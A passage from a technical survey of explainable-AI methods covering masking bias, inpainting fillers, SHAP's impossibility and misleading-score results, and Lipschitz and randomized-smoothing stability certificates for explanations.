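| BreakHis (breast tissue images) | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.0219 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA (text) | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.0268 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA (text) | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
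| PhysioNet (table) | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.0056 | 0.081 | 0.0050 |
| Breast Cancer (table) | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
| Cardiotocography (table) | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

MCal had the lowest bias on seven datasets. On the brain scans, retraining left less than a tenth as much bias as MCal, and on PhysioNet the two had almost the same bias. Changing the filler made the bias worse on five datasets. Some of the differences from changing the filler may be noise, because Sridhar and colleagues describe both the original and the "different" filler for tabular data as column averages.

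The comparison with retraining gave MCal one advantage, which was a separate correction for each masking rate (16 for images, 10 for text and tabular data). The retrained model had to handle every rate after training at a masking rate of one half. Sridhar and colleagues report that a single correction for all rates typically did worse than retraining. In longer training runs on tabular data, retraining sometimes beat MCal.

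Built-in masking uses the model's own way of ignoring missing features, such as attention masks for the transformers and XGBoost's handling of blank cells. It barely helped on medical images, although deleting tokens had removed the skew in Jain and colleagues' experiment on photographs. The two experiments used different images and transformers of different sizes, and Sridhar and colleagues note that nobody knows how the bias depends on how varied the data are and the type of model.

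Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the bias is often a superficial feature of the outputs, since a correction as simple as MCal removes most of it. This is convincing for the overall class frequencies, which are all that the KL measure captures. There is also some evidence that MCal improves explanations. After the correction, the brain-scan patches that LIME and SHAP ranked highest preserved more of the model's original confidence when shown alone, which is a graded version of the consistency test. Hiding these patches also reduced the model's confidence less. They interpret this as greater robustness, but it could equally mean that the patches mattered less.

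MCal needs the model's logits, which some commercial services withhold. It can also overfit when there are many classes, because W and b contain 1,001,000 parameters for 1,000 classes. Sridhar and colleagues add that an affine correction may not be enough for some types of model, and that other biases remain. Even if the average bias over random masks is low, a single bad mask could still break incremental stability.

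### Photorealistic fillers

Filling the gaps with realistic content is another way to make masked images less strange. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) first tried eight simple colour fillers for LIME, such as black and the average colour of neighbouring superpixels. On one photograph of a sticking plaster, none of them made the plaster the highest-scoring superpixel. They then developed LILI, which fills the gaps using LaMa, a neural network that paints in plausible content. They compared LILI with LIME-G, an earlier method that uses an older inpainting network.

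LaMa sometimes restored the objects that had been masked. In a photograph with three rose hips masked, it painted them back in, guided by a few leftover pixels at the edges. Widening the masked area by a few pixels solved this, but the wider areas overlap neighbouring superpixels.

| Method | Distance from real images | Rerun agreement (Kendall's W) | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, average colours | 30.5 | 0.889 | 4.4 |
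| LILI | 6.7 | 0.852 | 12.1–12.6 |
| LIME-G | 56.5 | 0.723 | 8.7–9.2 |

The distance compares the internal activations that real and altered images produce in an image classifier, so lower values mean more realistic images. By this measure, the older inpainting network produced less realistic images than filling with plain average colours did. Kendall's W runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Lindl and colleagues calculated it for the top ten superpixels over ten runs on each of 100 photographs.

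LILI was the most realistic method but slightly less repeatable than LIME. Lindl and colleagues suggest that this is because average colours give a superpixel the same filler every time, whereas an inpainting network's filler depends on which other superpixels are hidden. This dependence can be useful because an object that spans two superpixels disappears only when both are hidden.

They also cropped each photograph to its highest-scoring regions and scored the crop by how confidently the classifier recognised it, with a penalty for large crops. Lower scores are better, and LILI's best setting averaged −1.82, compared with −1.63 for LIME. Choosing a method by rerun agreement alone would therefore have favoured LIME, which did worse on this test.

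### Superpixels, text boxes and grids

The choice of features can matter more than the filler. Superpixels suit natural photographs, where an object often has a fairly uniform colour, but on a scanned page they cut across words and columns. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 to classify scanned documents and used LIME to explain its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They compared two superpixel algorithms, Quickshift (LIME's default) and SLIC, with boxes around the text and with regular grids, and filled the masked regions with black in every case.

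| Features | Rerun agreement (rank correlation) | Insertion score (higher is better) | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

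Telnoff and colleagues attribute the better agreement partly to features that match the page's structure. But the plain 4 × 4 grid, which ignores that structure, had the highest agreement, and agreement fell as the grids became finer. The number of features therefore seems to matter more for rerun stability than whether they match the page's structure. With more features, LIME must estimate more coefficients from the same number of masked copies.

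The insertion score starts from a masked page and restores the regions in order of importance, while the deletion score starts from the full page and hides them in that order. Each score is the classifier's average confidence along the way. Text boxes did best on both, but their insertion score fell from 0.764 to 0.179 when Telnoff and colleagues added the page background as another feature that could be hidden. Quickshift's low deletion score is also hard to interpret, because a ResNet may lose confidence when any black patches appear, as Jain and colleagues found on photographs.

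The choice of features also affected whether LIME revealed a known shortcut. Many pages in this collection carry identification codes that reveal the class, and classifiers learn to rely on them. Among 60 pages, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first on 15. With SLIC superpixels, the code reached the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other 10 was about 39. The comparison is biased towards text boxes because Telnoff and colleagues selected the 15 pages on which text boxes had succeeded. It still shows that LIME can miss a shortcut with superpixels that it finds with text boxes.

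### Hiding a biased model, and the choice of filler distribution

If masked inputs look unusual, a dishonest developer can use the difference to hide a model's bias. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model can discriminate on realistic inputs but behave harmlessly on the artificial ones that LIME and SHAP generate, so the explanations don't reveal the bias. Rerunning the explainer would not help, since it could produce the same misleading explanation every time.

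The vulnerability depends on the filler. Write x_S for the visible features, b for a fixed set of filler values, x′ for a random example from the data and E for an average over such examples. The three ways of replacing a loan applicant's age (a fixed number, random customers' ages or matching customers' ages) then correspond to three definitions of the output v(S):

- Baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest)
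- Marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, x′_rest)]
- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, x′_rest) | x′_S = x_S]

Sarpong and Commey note that the marginal and conditional definitions agree in general only when the features are independent of one another.

Lin and colleagues proved why the choice matters for deception. Suppose two models, f and g, have outputs between −1 and 1 and differ by at most ε on realistic inputs. If a share Q of the filled-in inputs is realistic, then

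|v_f(S) − v_g(S)| ≤ εQ + 2(1 − Q)

With exact conditional fillers, every filled-in input is realistic, so Q is 1 and the bound is ε. Models that behave alike on realistic inputs must then have similar masked outputs. If only half of the filled-in inputs are realistic and ε is 0.01, the bound is 1.005, which is uninformative because two probabilities can differ by at most 1.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, compared marginal and conditional fillers on US census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it to suppress its direct use of the person's sex. The two versions gave the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The adjusted model's average SHAP score for sex was zero with marginal fillers, but the two versions had similar explanations with conditional fillers. Other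 columns can reveal a person's sex, so a model can depend on it without using the sex column.

Frye and colleagues also tested both fillers on artificial data where they knew which features made an example anomalous. Each example had 20 features and was anomalous if its first five broke the usual pattern. With marginal fillers, SHAP failed to give those five features the highest scores in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two thirds at the highest. Conditional fillers caused far fewer errors. The marginal fillers caused errors because they broke the pattern themselves, and the detector flagged the resulting anomalies.

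Conditional fillers can give credit to a feature the model never uses, because that feature helps to predict others that the model does use. An auditor looking for indirect discrimination may want this, but a developer tracing a fault in the model may not. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) argue that such explanations depend too heavily on the data distribution and can mislead. Their alternative, ManifoldShap, keeps the marginal approach's focus on the model but evaluates the model only on realistic inputs. *RelShap* (2026) cautions that ManifoldShap's results may depend on the quality of the classifier used to identify realistic inputs.

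Few if any real examples match all the visible features of an image or a wide table, so the analyst usually has to estimate conditional fillers with another model. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that the explanations inherit that model's errors. The fillers therefore protect against deception only as well as they are estimated. Realistic fillers also do not necessarily make explanations easier to understand. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to a version of SHAP that draws every hidden feature independently, which makes unrealistic combinations even more common.

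Since no filler suits every purpose, *OperatorSHAP* (2026) recommends reporting the filler along with the scores. Stability claims need to specify both the filler and the grid. A radius of 1 allows one sixteenth of the page to be revealed on a 4 × 4 grid, but only one three-hundredth on a 30 × 10 grid. The filler determines which inputs the classifier receives at that radius, so a guarantee obtained with black patches does not carry over to patches filled with average colours or by inpainting.

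## Mathematical results on why the scores carry no guarantee of their own

Sampling noise and unrealistic fillers caused much of the instability in the experiments, but several mathematical results show that calculating the scores exactly with a well-chosen filler is not a cure. These results concern exact scores, which are identical on every run.

### Exact Shapley values can select an unstable explanation

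The table describes two classifiers invented for illustration, each with three features. It gives the probability of class A for every mask, and a classifier predicts A when that probability exceeds 0.5.

| Visible features | Jagged classifier | Additive classifier |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.633 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.433 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.3 | 0.567 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.9 | 0.967 |
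| 2 and 3 | 0.4 | 0.367 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.9 | 0.900 |

With three features, the Shapley formula gives a weight of ⅓ to the change a feature makes when it comes first or last, and ⅙ to the change it makes when it comes second, after one particular other feature. For the jagged classifier, the scores are:

s₁ = ⅓ × 0.7 + ⅙ × 0.2 + ⅙ × 0.6 + ⅓ × 0.5 = 0.533

s₂ = ⅓ × 0 + ⅙ × (−0.5) + ⅙ × 0.1 + ⅓ × 0 = −0.067

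s₃ = ⅓ × 0.2 + ⅙ × 0.1 + ⅙ × 0.3 + ⅓ × 0.6 = 0.333

An explanation that keeps only the top feature selects feature 1. Feature 1 alone gives class A, as does the full input, so the explanation is consistent. But also revealing feature 2 cuts the probability from 0.8 to 0.3 and flips the prediction, and revealing feature 3 then flips it back. The explanation is therefore neither incrementally nor decrementally stable, even at radius 1. Feature 2's score is a poor indicator of this instability, because the large drop occurs in only one of the six possible orders of revealing the features.

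The additive classifier's output is always 0.1 plus the scores of the visible features, and it has the same Shapley values as the jagged one. But it predicts A whenever feature 1 is visible, so the same explanation is completely stable for this classifier. Someone who knew only the scores and the outputs for the empty and full masks could not tell the two classifiers apart. Running the classifier on all four masks that keep feature 1 visible would show whether the explanation is stable, but the number of such masks doubles with each additional feature.

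Shapley's rule is the only way of sharing credit among features that satisfies four axioms. The scores must add up to the total change in output. Two features that always make the same difference must get equal scores, and a feature that never makes a difference must get 0. If a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its scores must be the sums of theirs. These axioms constrain how credit is shared but not how the prediction behaves on larger subsets of features, and none of them involves the predicted class.

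### Why scores can be no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a related result about small changes to a feature's value. They asked whether the scores can be used to determine, for example, whether a slightly higher income would help or hurt a loan application, or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

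Their theorems apply to methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the prediction minus the background average, f(x) − E[f(X)]. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), feature j gets the score it would get if fⱼ were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a straight line from a baseline input to x. LIME generally does not have both, so the theorems do not cover it.

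A model with a single feature shows that a score need not reflect how the model behaves near the applicant. With only one feature, completeness makes the score equal to f(x) minus the average output. Suppose the model's output for the applicant is 0.6 and rises with income near her current income. If the average over all applicants is 0.2, income gets a score of 0.4. If the average is 0.6 the score is 0, and if it is 0.8 the score is −0.2. The model can have any of these averages, depending on its outputs for people with very different incomes, without behaving differently near this applicant. A second model, whose output falls as her income rises, can have the same score as the first. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because the counterexample can be a model that ignores all but one of them.

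The proof requires continuous features and a background distribution with some values outside the range of interest, and a single training example there is enough. The model class must also include functions that behave in the specified way near x and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Sufficiently large ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, meet this condition. The scores do reveal the local behaviour of linear models, which do not meet it.

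Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test that sees only the scores and must decide between two behaviours, such as "rises with income" and "falls with income". The specificity is the probability that the test correctly recognises the first behaviour, and the sensitivity is the same for the second, each taken for the model on which the test does worst. For any complete and linear method,

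specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A perfect test would reach 2, and tossing a coin already achieves 1. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, summarise the theorem as proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both. (Their own theorem uses "stable" in yet another sense, for rankings that survive retraining the model.)

The bound describes the worst case over a class of models, so the scores could still be useful for the networks people actually train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and moved individual features by up to a tenth of their range. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would increase the output and at detecting which features mattered locally. On tabular data, plain gradients and a version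 of LIME that adds small random noise instead of hiding features sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing.

These tests are somewhat unfair to SHAP, which measures the effect of replacing a feature with background values rather than changing it slightly. But people do read the scores this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

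The way out that they propose is to define a concrete task and then query the model directly. To find out whether changing a feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε, an analyst can evaluate the model at random points in that range and look for any difference. This works if the model is Lipschitz in its input, meaning that its output changes by at most L per unit of input. A change of ε then cannot be an arbitrarily narrow spike, because the output must differ from its original value over a stretch of at least ε/L. The probability that q random queries all miss this stretch is at most

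(1 − ε/(Lδ))^q

Eleven queries detect the change with a probability above 90% when L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features at once require roughly 20,000 evaluations, and this number grows exponentially with the number of features. The impossibility theorem still applies to SHAP when the model is known to be Lipschitz.

Restricting the model more severely can help. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some patterns of predictions on other inputs that the prediction for x alone would allow. They proved that exact SHAP scores are uninformative when the model could be any decision tree, but informative when the tree is shallow enough. However, an explanation can be informative in this sense without showing whether the selected features guarantee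 the prediction.

### Misleading scores for Lipschitz models

Scores can also point to the wrong feature. In *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) call a feature relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the others take. They say SHAP fails when an irrelevant feature gets a score other than 0 or a relevant feature gets 0.

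One of their examples is a family of continuous regression models with two features. Each feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, and the input to explain is (1, 1). One member of the family simplifies to:

- f = x₁, if x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1
- f = 2x₁ − 1, if x₁ ≥ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1
- f = x₁ − 7(1 − x₁)(x₂ − 1), if x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 1
- f = x₁ + (x₁ − 1)(2 − x₂), if x₁ ≥ 1 and x₂ ≥ 1

If x₁ is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of x₂, so feature 1 guarantees the prediction on its own and feature 2 is irrelevant. Fixing only x₂ at 1 does not guarantee the prediction, because the output can still be anything from 0 to 3.

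The average output is 0.75 with both features hidden, 1 with only feature 1 visible, 1.25 with only feature 2 visible and 1 with both visible. The scores are:

s₁ = ½ × (1 − 0.75) + ½ × (1 − 1.25) = 0

s₂ = ½ × (1.25 − 0.75) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.25

The irrelevant feature gets all the credit. Feature 1 raises the average when it is added first and lowers it by the same amount when it is added second, so its effects cancel out. The Shapley axioms ensure that a feature with no effect gets a score of 0, but a feature that does have an effect can also get 0.

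The model is Lipschitz, since its output never changes by more than 8 per unit of either feature. Létoffé and colleagues also constructed examples that can be differentiated any number of times. They proved that an irrelevant feature can have the largest score in yes-or-no classifiers with any number of features from four up. A Lipschitz bound on the input therefore does not prevent misleading scores. The stability theorem for masks relies instead on Xue and colleagues' bound on switching features on and off.

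### Changing the value function

In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024), the same researchers argue that the fault lies in the value function v(S), not in Shapley's rule for sharing credit. SHAP uses the average output, and a feature can shift the average without having any say in the final prediction. They propose a replacement:

v_a(S) = 1 if the values of the features in S guarantee the prediction, and 0 otherwise

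In the two-feature example, v_a is 1 whenever feature 1 is visible and 0 otherwise, so feature 1 gets a score of 1 and feature 2 gets 0. Létoffé and colleagues proved that, with this value function, a feature's score is 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

Létoffé and colleagues also tried a milder change, in which v(S) is the share of inputs matching x on S that keep the prediction. On six small decision trees, the standard SHAP software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs. The modified version never did, and it took hardly any more time. The trees came from earlier work on SHAP's failures, so 43 in 112 is not a typical error rate. The milder change also doesn't fully fix the problem. When a yes-or-no classifier answers yes for x, "keeps the prediction" is the same function as the classifier itself, so the known counterexamples remain.

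The full repair requires computing the v_a scores, which is NP-hard even for some classifiers whose ordinary SHAP scores are easy to compute, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes nuSHAP, a tool that approximates the scores by sampling. For complex models, nuSHAP checks only a finite set of inputs to see whether the features guarantee the prediction, so the guarantee may fail outside that set.

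Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The averages ranged from 0 for a classifier of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a decision tree on an iris flower dataset. They conclude that the two tools are essentially uncorrelated, which is hard to reconcile with the iris result. Low overlap also does not show which ranking is better, because the tools compute different quantities.

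SHAP's original scores correctly measure how an estimate of the model's output should change when a feature's value becomes known. In the regression example, someone who knows neither feature and then learns that x₂ is 1 should raise her estimate from 0.75 to 1.25. The scores mislead only readers who take them to show which features guarantee the prediction, but that is the reading that matters for stability under masking.

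Even the corrected scores do not guarantee a stable selection. Suppose a model approves a loan if the applicant meets conditions 1 and 2, or conditions 3 and 4, and this applicant meets all four. By symmetry, each condition gets a corrected score of ¼, so an explanation that keeps two features may select conditions 1 and 3. If hidden conditions are filled in as "not met", the model rejects the applicant on those two alone, and the explanation is not even consistent.

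### Unstable, uninformative and misleading

Each of these failures can occur without the others. For example, an additive classifier might have an output of 0.3 when everything is hidden and scores of 0.4, 0.2 and −0.3. The scores are fully informative for a user who knows that the classifier is additive, because the user can calculate the output for any mask from them. The user can also see that feature 1 alone is an unstable explanation, since the output is 0.7 with feature 1 alone, 0.4 when feature 3 is added, and 0.6 for the full input. Conversely, the additive classifier in the table has a stable explanation, but a user who does not know that it is additive cannot learn this from its scores.

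A new value function can stop the scores from misleading, and direct queries can answer questions that the scores leave open. Guaranteeing stability under masking without checking every mask requires a limit on how much the class probabilities can change from one mask to the next. The jagged classifier has no useful limit, because revealing a single feature can change its probability of class A by 0.7.

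## The proof that a Lipschitz classifier gives limited stability

An explanation is fully stable if the predicted class stays the same whichever features are added to the selected ones. Any larger selection that contains a fully stable one is also fully stable. For example, if 16 patches of a photograph form a fully stable explanation, adding a 17th gives another one, because every set that contains the 17 also contains the 16.

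Xue and colleagues describe the requirement as monotone-like behaviour. The predicted class must remain more probable than every other class as patches are added, but its probability need not rise with each patch.

Full stability is easy to check for an additive classifier. Each feature raises or lowers the predicted class's lead over a given rival by a fixed amount, so the worst case is the set that reveals exactly the features that lower it. In a neural network, the effect of a feature depends on which others are visible, as with "dull" in "not a dull moment", so any of the 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ larger sets could change the class. Xue's answer to how to guarantee full stability for real models is "You probably can't!" (*CIS 7000 Lecture 20 Part 2*, lecture slides).

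### The theorem and its proof

Xue and colleagues instead limit how much any one feature can do. A classifier is λ-Lipschitz in the mask if, for every class c and any two masks α and α′,

|f_c(x⊙α) − f_c(x⊙α′)| ≤ λ‖α − α′‖₁

where f_c is the probability of class c. Switching one feature on or off changes each probability by at most λ, and switching three changes it by at most 3λ. The smallest valid λ for an input is the largest change that any single switch can cause. For the jagged classifier with three features, that is 0.7. Every classifier satisfies the condition with λ = 1, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the condition is only informative for smaller values.

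Write p_A(α) for the highest class probability under mask α and p_B(α) for the second highest. Their difference is the confidence gap. The theorem gives two radii:

r_inc = [p_A(φ(x)) − p_B(φ(x))] / (2λ)

r_dec = [p_A(1) − p_B(1)] / (2λ)

The incremental radius depends on the gap when only the selected features are visible, and the decremental radius on the gap for the full input.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the selected features give class A, and r more features appear. The probability of A falls by at most λr. Every other class starts at p_B or lower and rises by at most λr. Class A therefore keeps its lead if

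p_A − λr > p_B + λr

which is the same as r < (p_A − p_B)/(2λ). For the decremental radius, the argument starts from the full input and hides features instead.

Suppose the selected patches give "goldfish" a probability of 0.90 and "axolotl" 0.05, and λ is ¼. The gap is 0.85 and the radius is 0.85/0.5 = 1.7. After one more patch, "goldfish" has at least 0.65 and "axolotl" at most 0.30, so the label holds. After two, the bounds are 0.40 and 0.55, so the label could change, and the theorem therefore certifies stability for only one added patch.

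Xue and colleagues allow r to equal the formula's value, but the bounds then permit a tie between A and B, so a strict inequality is safer. The decremental argument shows only that the predicted class stays the same as for the full input, so it gives decremental stability only if the explanation is consistent. Running the classifier once on the selected features shows whether it is.

Research on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier, relies on the same reasoning. In the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) divide the gap between the top two scores by √2 × L to get the radius within which the top class is guaranteed not to change. Here L bounds how fast the whole list of scores can change with the input's values. The factor is √2 instead of 2 because they measure the change in all the scores as a single straight-line distance, while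 Xue and colleagues bound each class separately. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the gap and the Lipschitz constant alone.

In the worst case described in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, the leading class loses half the gap and a single rival class gains the other half.

### Why λ must be at most ½

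A mask either includes a feature or leaves it out, so a radius of 0.85 covers only the starting mask. A certificate covers other masks only if its radius is at least 1. Since the gap cannot exceed 1, the radius cannot exceed 1/(2λ), as DebugML also points out. Reaching radius 1 therefore requires a λ of ½ or less. At λ = ½, the classifier would have to be completely certain, and even then the bounds would allow a tie.

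| λ | Ceiling on the radius | Gap to exceed for one certified feature | Features certified at a gap of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 4 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 1/16 | 8 | 0.125 | 6 |

The table holds the gap fixed, but a smaller λ usually makes a large gap harder to reach. At λ = 0, hiding or revealing features has no effect on the classifier's output. Since all inputs look the same once every feature is hidden, the classifier would have to give them all the same answer.

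### When the two radii add up to full stability

With 16 of 64 patches selected, the incremental and decremental radii together give full stability if both are 24. The incremental radius preserves the class of the selected features, and the decremental radius preserves the class of the full input. A mask that reveals exactly 24 of the 48 unselected patches falls within both radii. It can have only one class, so the two preserved classes must be the same, and no separate consistency check is needed. Xue and colleagues round half the number of unselected features up to ensure this overlap. With 47 unselected patches, two radii of 23 would cover every mask without overlapping, and the label could still switch from "axolotl" to "goldfish" between the 23rd and 24th patch. The radii can differ, as long as their sum is at least the number of unselected features.

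### The condition is stronger than stability requires

The proof never uses the fact that the switched features were unselected, so it holds for every mask within r switches of the starting point, including masks that hide selected features. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their condition stronger than necessary.

This excess limits the radii that the theorem can certify. If it certified a radius of 16 or more for a selection of 16 patches, the label would have to stay the same when all 16 were hidden. Hiding them leaves a blank image, which has the same label whichever photograph it came from. For any photograph with a different label from the blank image, the certified incremental radius is therefore at most 15. The theorem cannot certify the two radii of 24 for such a photograph, however small λ is. It could still certify full stability with an incremental radius of 15 and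 a decremental radius of 33, but the decremental radius requires λ to be below 1/66.

For the additive classifier with three features, the explanation consisting of feature 1 alone is fully stable, but the theorem guarantees no stability for it. Revealing feature 1 raises the probability of class A from 0.1 to 0.633, so λ is at least 0.533, which is too large for the theorem to apply. That jump is irrelevant to the explanation's stability, which depends only on masks that keep feature 1 visible. Among those masks, the probability of class A falls only when feature 2 is revealed, and that drop of 0.067 is too small to change the class.

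To guarantee stability, it would be enough to limit how far the leading class's score can fall and its rivals' scores can rise when unselected features appear. Xue and colleagues use the Lipschitz condition because it is one of the few properties that researchers can guarantee for arbitrary models at scale. Jin and colleagues add that the condition applies a global constant to the stability of a particular explanation, which makes the radii conservative. The constant λ must be large enough to cover the most volatile feature in any combination, however unusual, and the same λ then applies to all the other features.

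The extra strength is useful in one case, when a selected patch is swapped for an unselected one. The swap takes two switches, so a certified radius of 2 covers it. For example, if the patches ranked 16th and 17th have nearly equal scores and trade places on a rerun, the new selection is guaranteed to give the same class as the old one, although the list of selected patches has changed.

### The theorem applies to any selection

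Xue and colleagues state the theorem for any explanation method, and the proof does not depend on how the analyst chose the features. If the classifier gives "goldfish" 0.90 and "axolotl" 0.05 from the 16 chosen patches, the radius at λ = ¼ is 1.7, whether LIME, SHAP or a random number generator picked them. The decremental formula does not contain φ(x), so all consistent explanations of the same input get the same decremental radius, which gives no basis for choosing between them.

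The incremental radius depends on the selection through the gap. It is larger when the selection leaves the classifier more confident, so the certificate is evidence that the selected features are enough for the prediction. The certificate is weak evidence about the quality of the explainer, and Jin and colleagues found in experiments that it was hard to tell explanation methods apart using such certificates.

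The theorem also does not make the scores more repeatable. In the photograph of two goldfish, a selection of either fish may receive a certificate. If SHAP hides features in the same way, the Lipschitz condition does limit each SHAP score to between −λ and λ, because the score is an average of changes no larger than λ. But this limit does not determine the order of the scores, and the reruns by Hwang and colleagues showed that a large confidence gap does not either. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) argues for certifying the explanation separately, by bounding how much it changes when the input or the conditions change slightly.

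A certificate also does not show that the label is right. Brau and colleagues point out that when the input's values change, a classifier that is confidently wrong stays wrong throughout the certified range. The same is true when the input is masked.

### Lipschitz in the input and Lipschitz in the mask

Most work on Lipschitz classifiers concerns small changes to the input's values, such as slightly brighter pixels. A classifier is L-Lipschitz in the input if each class probability changes by at most L times the straight-line distance between two inputs. This implies the condition on masks. Replacing feature i with zeros moves the input by ‖xᵢ‖₂, the square root of the sum of the feature's squared values, so

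λ ≤ L × maxᵢ ‖xᵢ‖₂

A patch of 28 by 28 pixels with three colour channels contains 2,352 numbers. If they are all near 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, the patch's norm is about 0.5 × √2,352, or 24. To guarantee a λ of ½ in this way, L must be about 0.02 or less, and for a λ of ¼, about 0.01 or less. If the filler is instead the patch's average colour, and the pixels typically differ from it by 0.2, hiding the patch moves the input by about 10, so L can be more than twice as large for the same λ.

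The formula with λ also gives a weaker guarantee than applying the input bound directly. Straight-line distance grows with the square root of the number of patches, so revealing four patches moves the image at most twice as far as revealing one can. With a gap of 0.85 and L times the largest norm equal to ¼, the direct bound certifies two patches, while the formula with λ certifies one.

The converse does not hold. Suppose a classifier raises the probability of "goldfish" by 0.2 when the average brightness of a certain patch is above 0.5, and ignores everything else. Its λ is 0.2, but a tiny change in brightness can change the probability by the full 0.2, so no value of L is large enough.

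Current classifiers with guarantees on the input cover only changes much smaller than revealing a whole patch. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained image classifiers with up to two billion parameters, designed to keep the Lipschitz constant of their scores at 1. On ImageNet, their largest model classified 41.0% of photographs correctly. For 22.4% of photographs, the label was correct and provably stayed the same under any change within a distance of 1. Revealing one mid-grey patch on a black background moves the image about 24 times as far. However, these guarantees cover changes in every direction, while stability under masking requires guarantees in only a few directions.

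Transformers are even harder to bound because their attention layers multiply parts of the input by one another, so the output can change at an unlimited rate as the values grow. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified distances comparable to those of convolutional networks. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and Cesista, 2025) kept the bound below 10 for a language model with 145 million parameters, which reached 21% accuracy on internet text. Matching an ordinary model's 39.4% accuracy raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴. The true Lipschitz constant may be much smaller, but a certificate can use only a proven bound.

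Masks avoid this obstacle because even a transformer has a λ of at most 1, but proving that λ is below ½ is difficult. Measuring λ directly for one image with 64 patches would require comparing every pair of masks that differ in a single patch, about 5.9 × 10²⁰ pairs. Xue and colleagues instead build a new classifier that averages the old one's outputs over randomly masked copies of the input, which fixes λ in advance.

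## Making a classifier Lipschitz by random masking

Randomized smoothing averages a classifier's outputs over randomly altered copies of the input. Researchers first used it to defend classifiers against adversarial examples, and Xue and colleagues adapted it to masks.

### Randomized smoothing with added noise

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a smoothed classifier from any trained classifier, called the base classifier. To classify an image, the smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise to every pixel value, runs the base classifier on the result, repeats this many times, and returns the most common class. Two nearby images produce largely the same noisy copies, so how often the base classifier returns each class cannot differ much between them.

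Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the leading class A comes up with probability p_A, and every other class comes up with probability at most p_B. The smoothed classifier's answer then stays the same for every image within a straight-line distance of

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. If σ is 0.5, and "goldfish" comes up in 90% of copies and "axolotl" in 5%, R is 0.73. Cohen and colleagues proved that these two probabilities alone cannot justify a larger radius. On ImageNet, one of their classifiers gave a correct and certified answer within distance 1 for 37% of photographs, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt, the network with a built-in Lipschitz constant.

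The method works with a base classifier of any size or design, but nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network. The certificate therefore relies on an estimate and has a small chance of being wrong. Brau and colleagues see this and the amount of computation required as the main obstacles to using the method.

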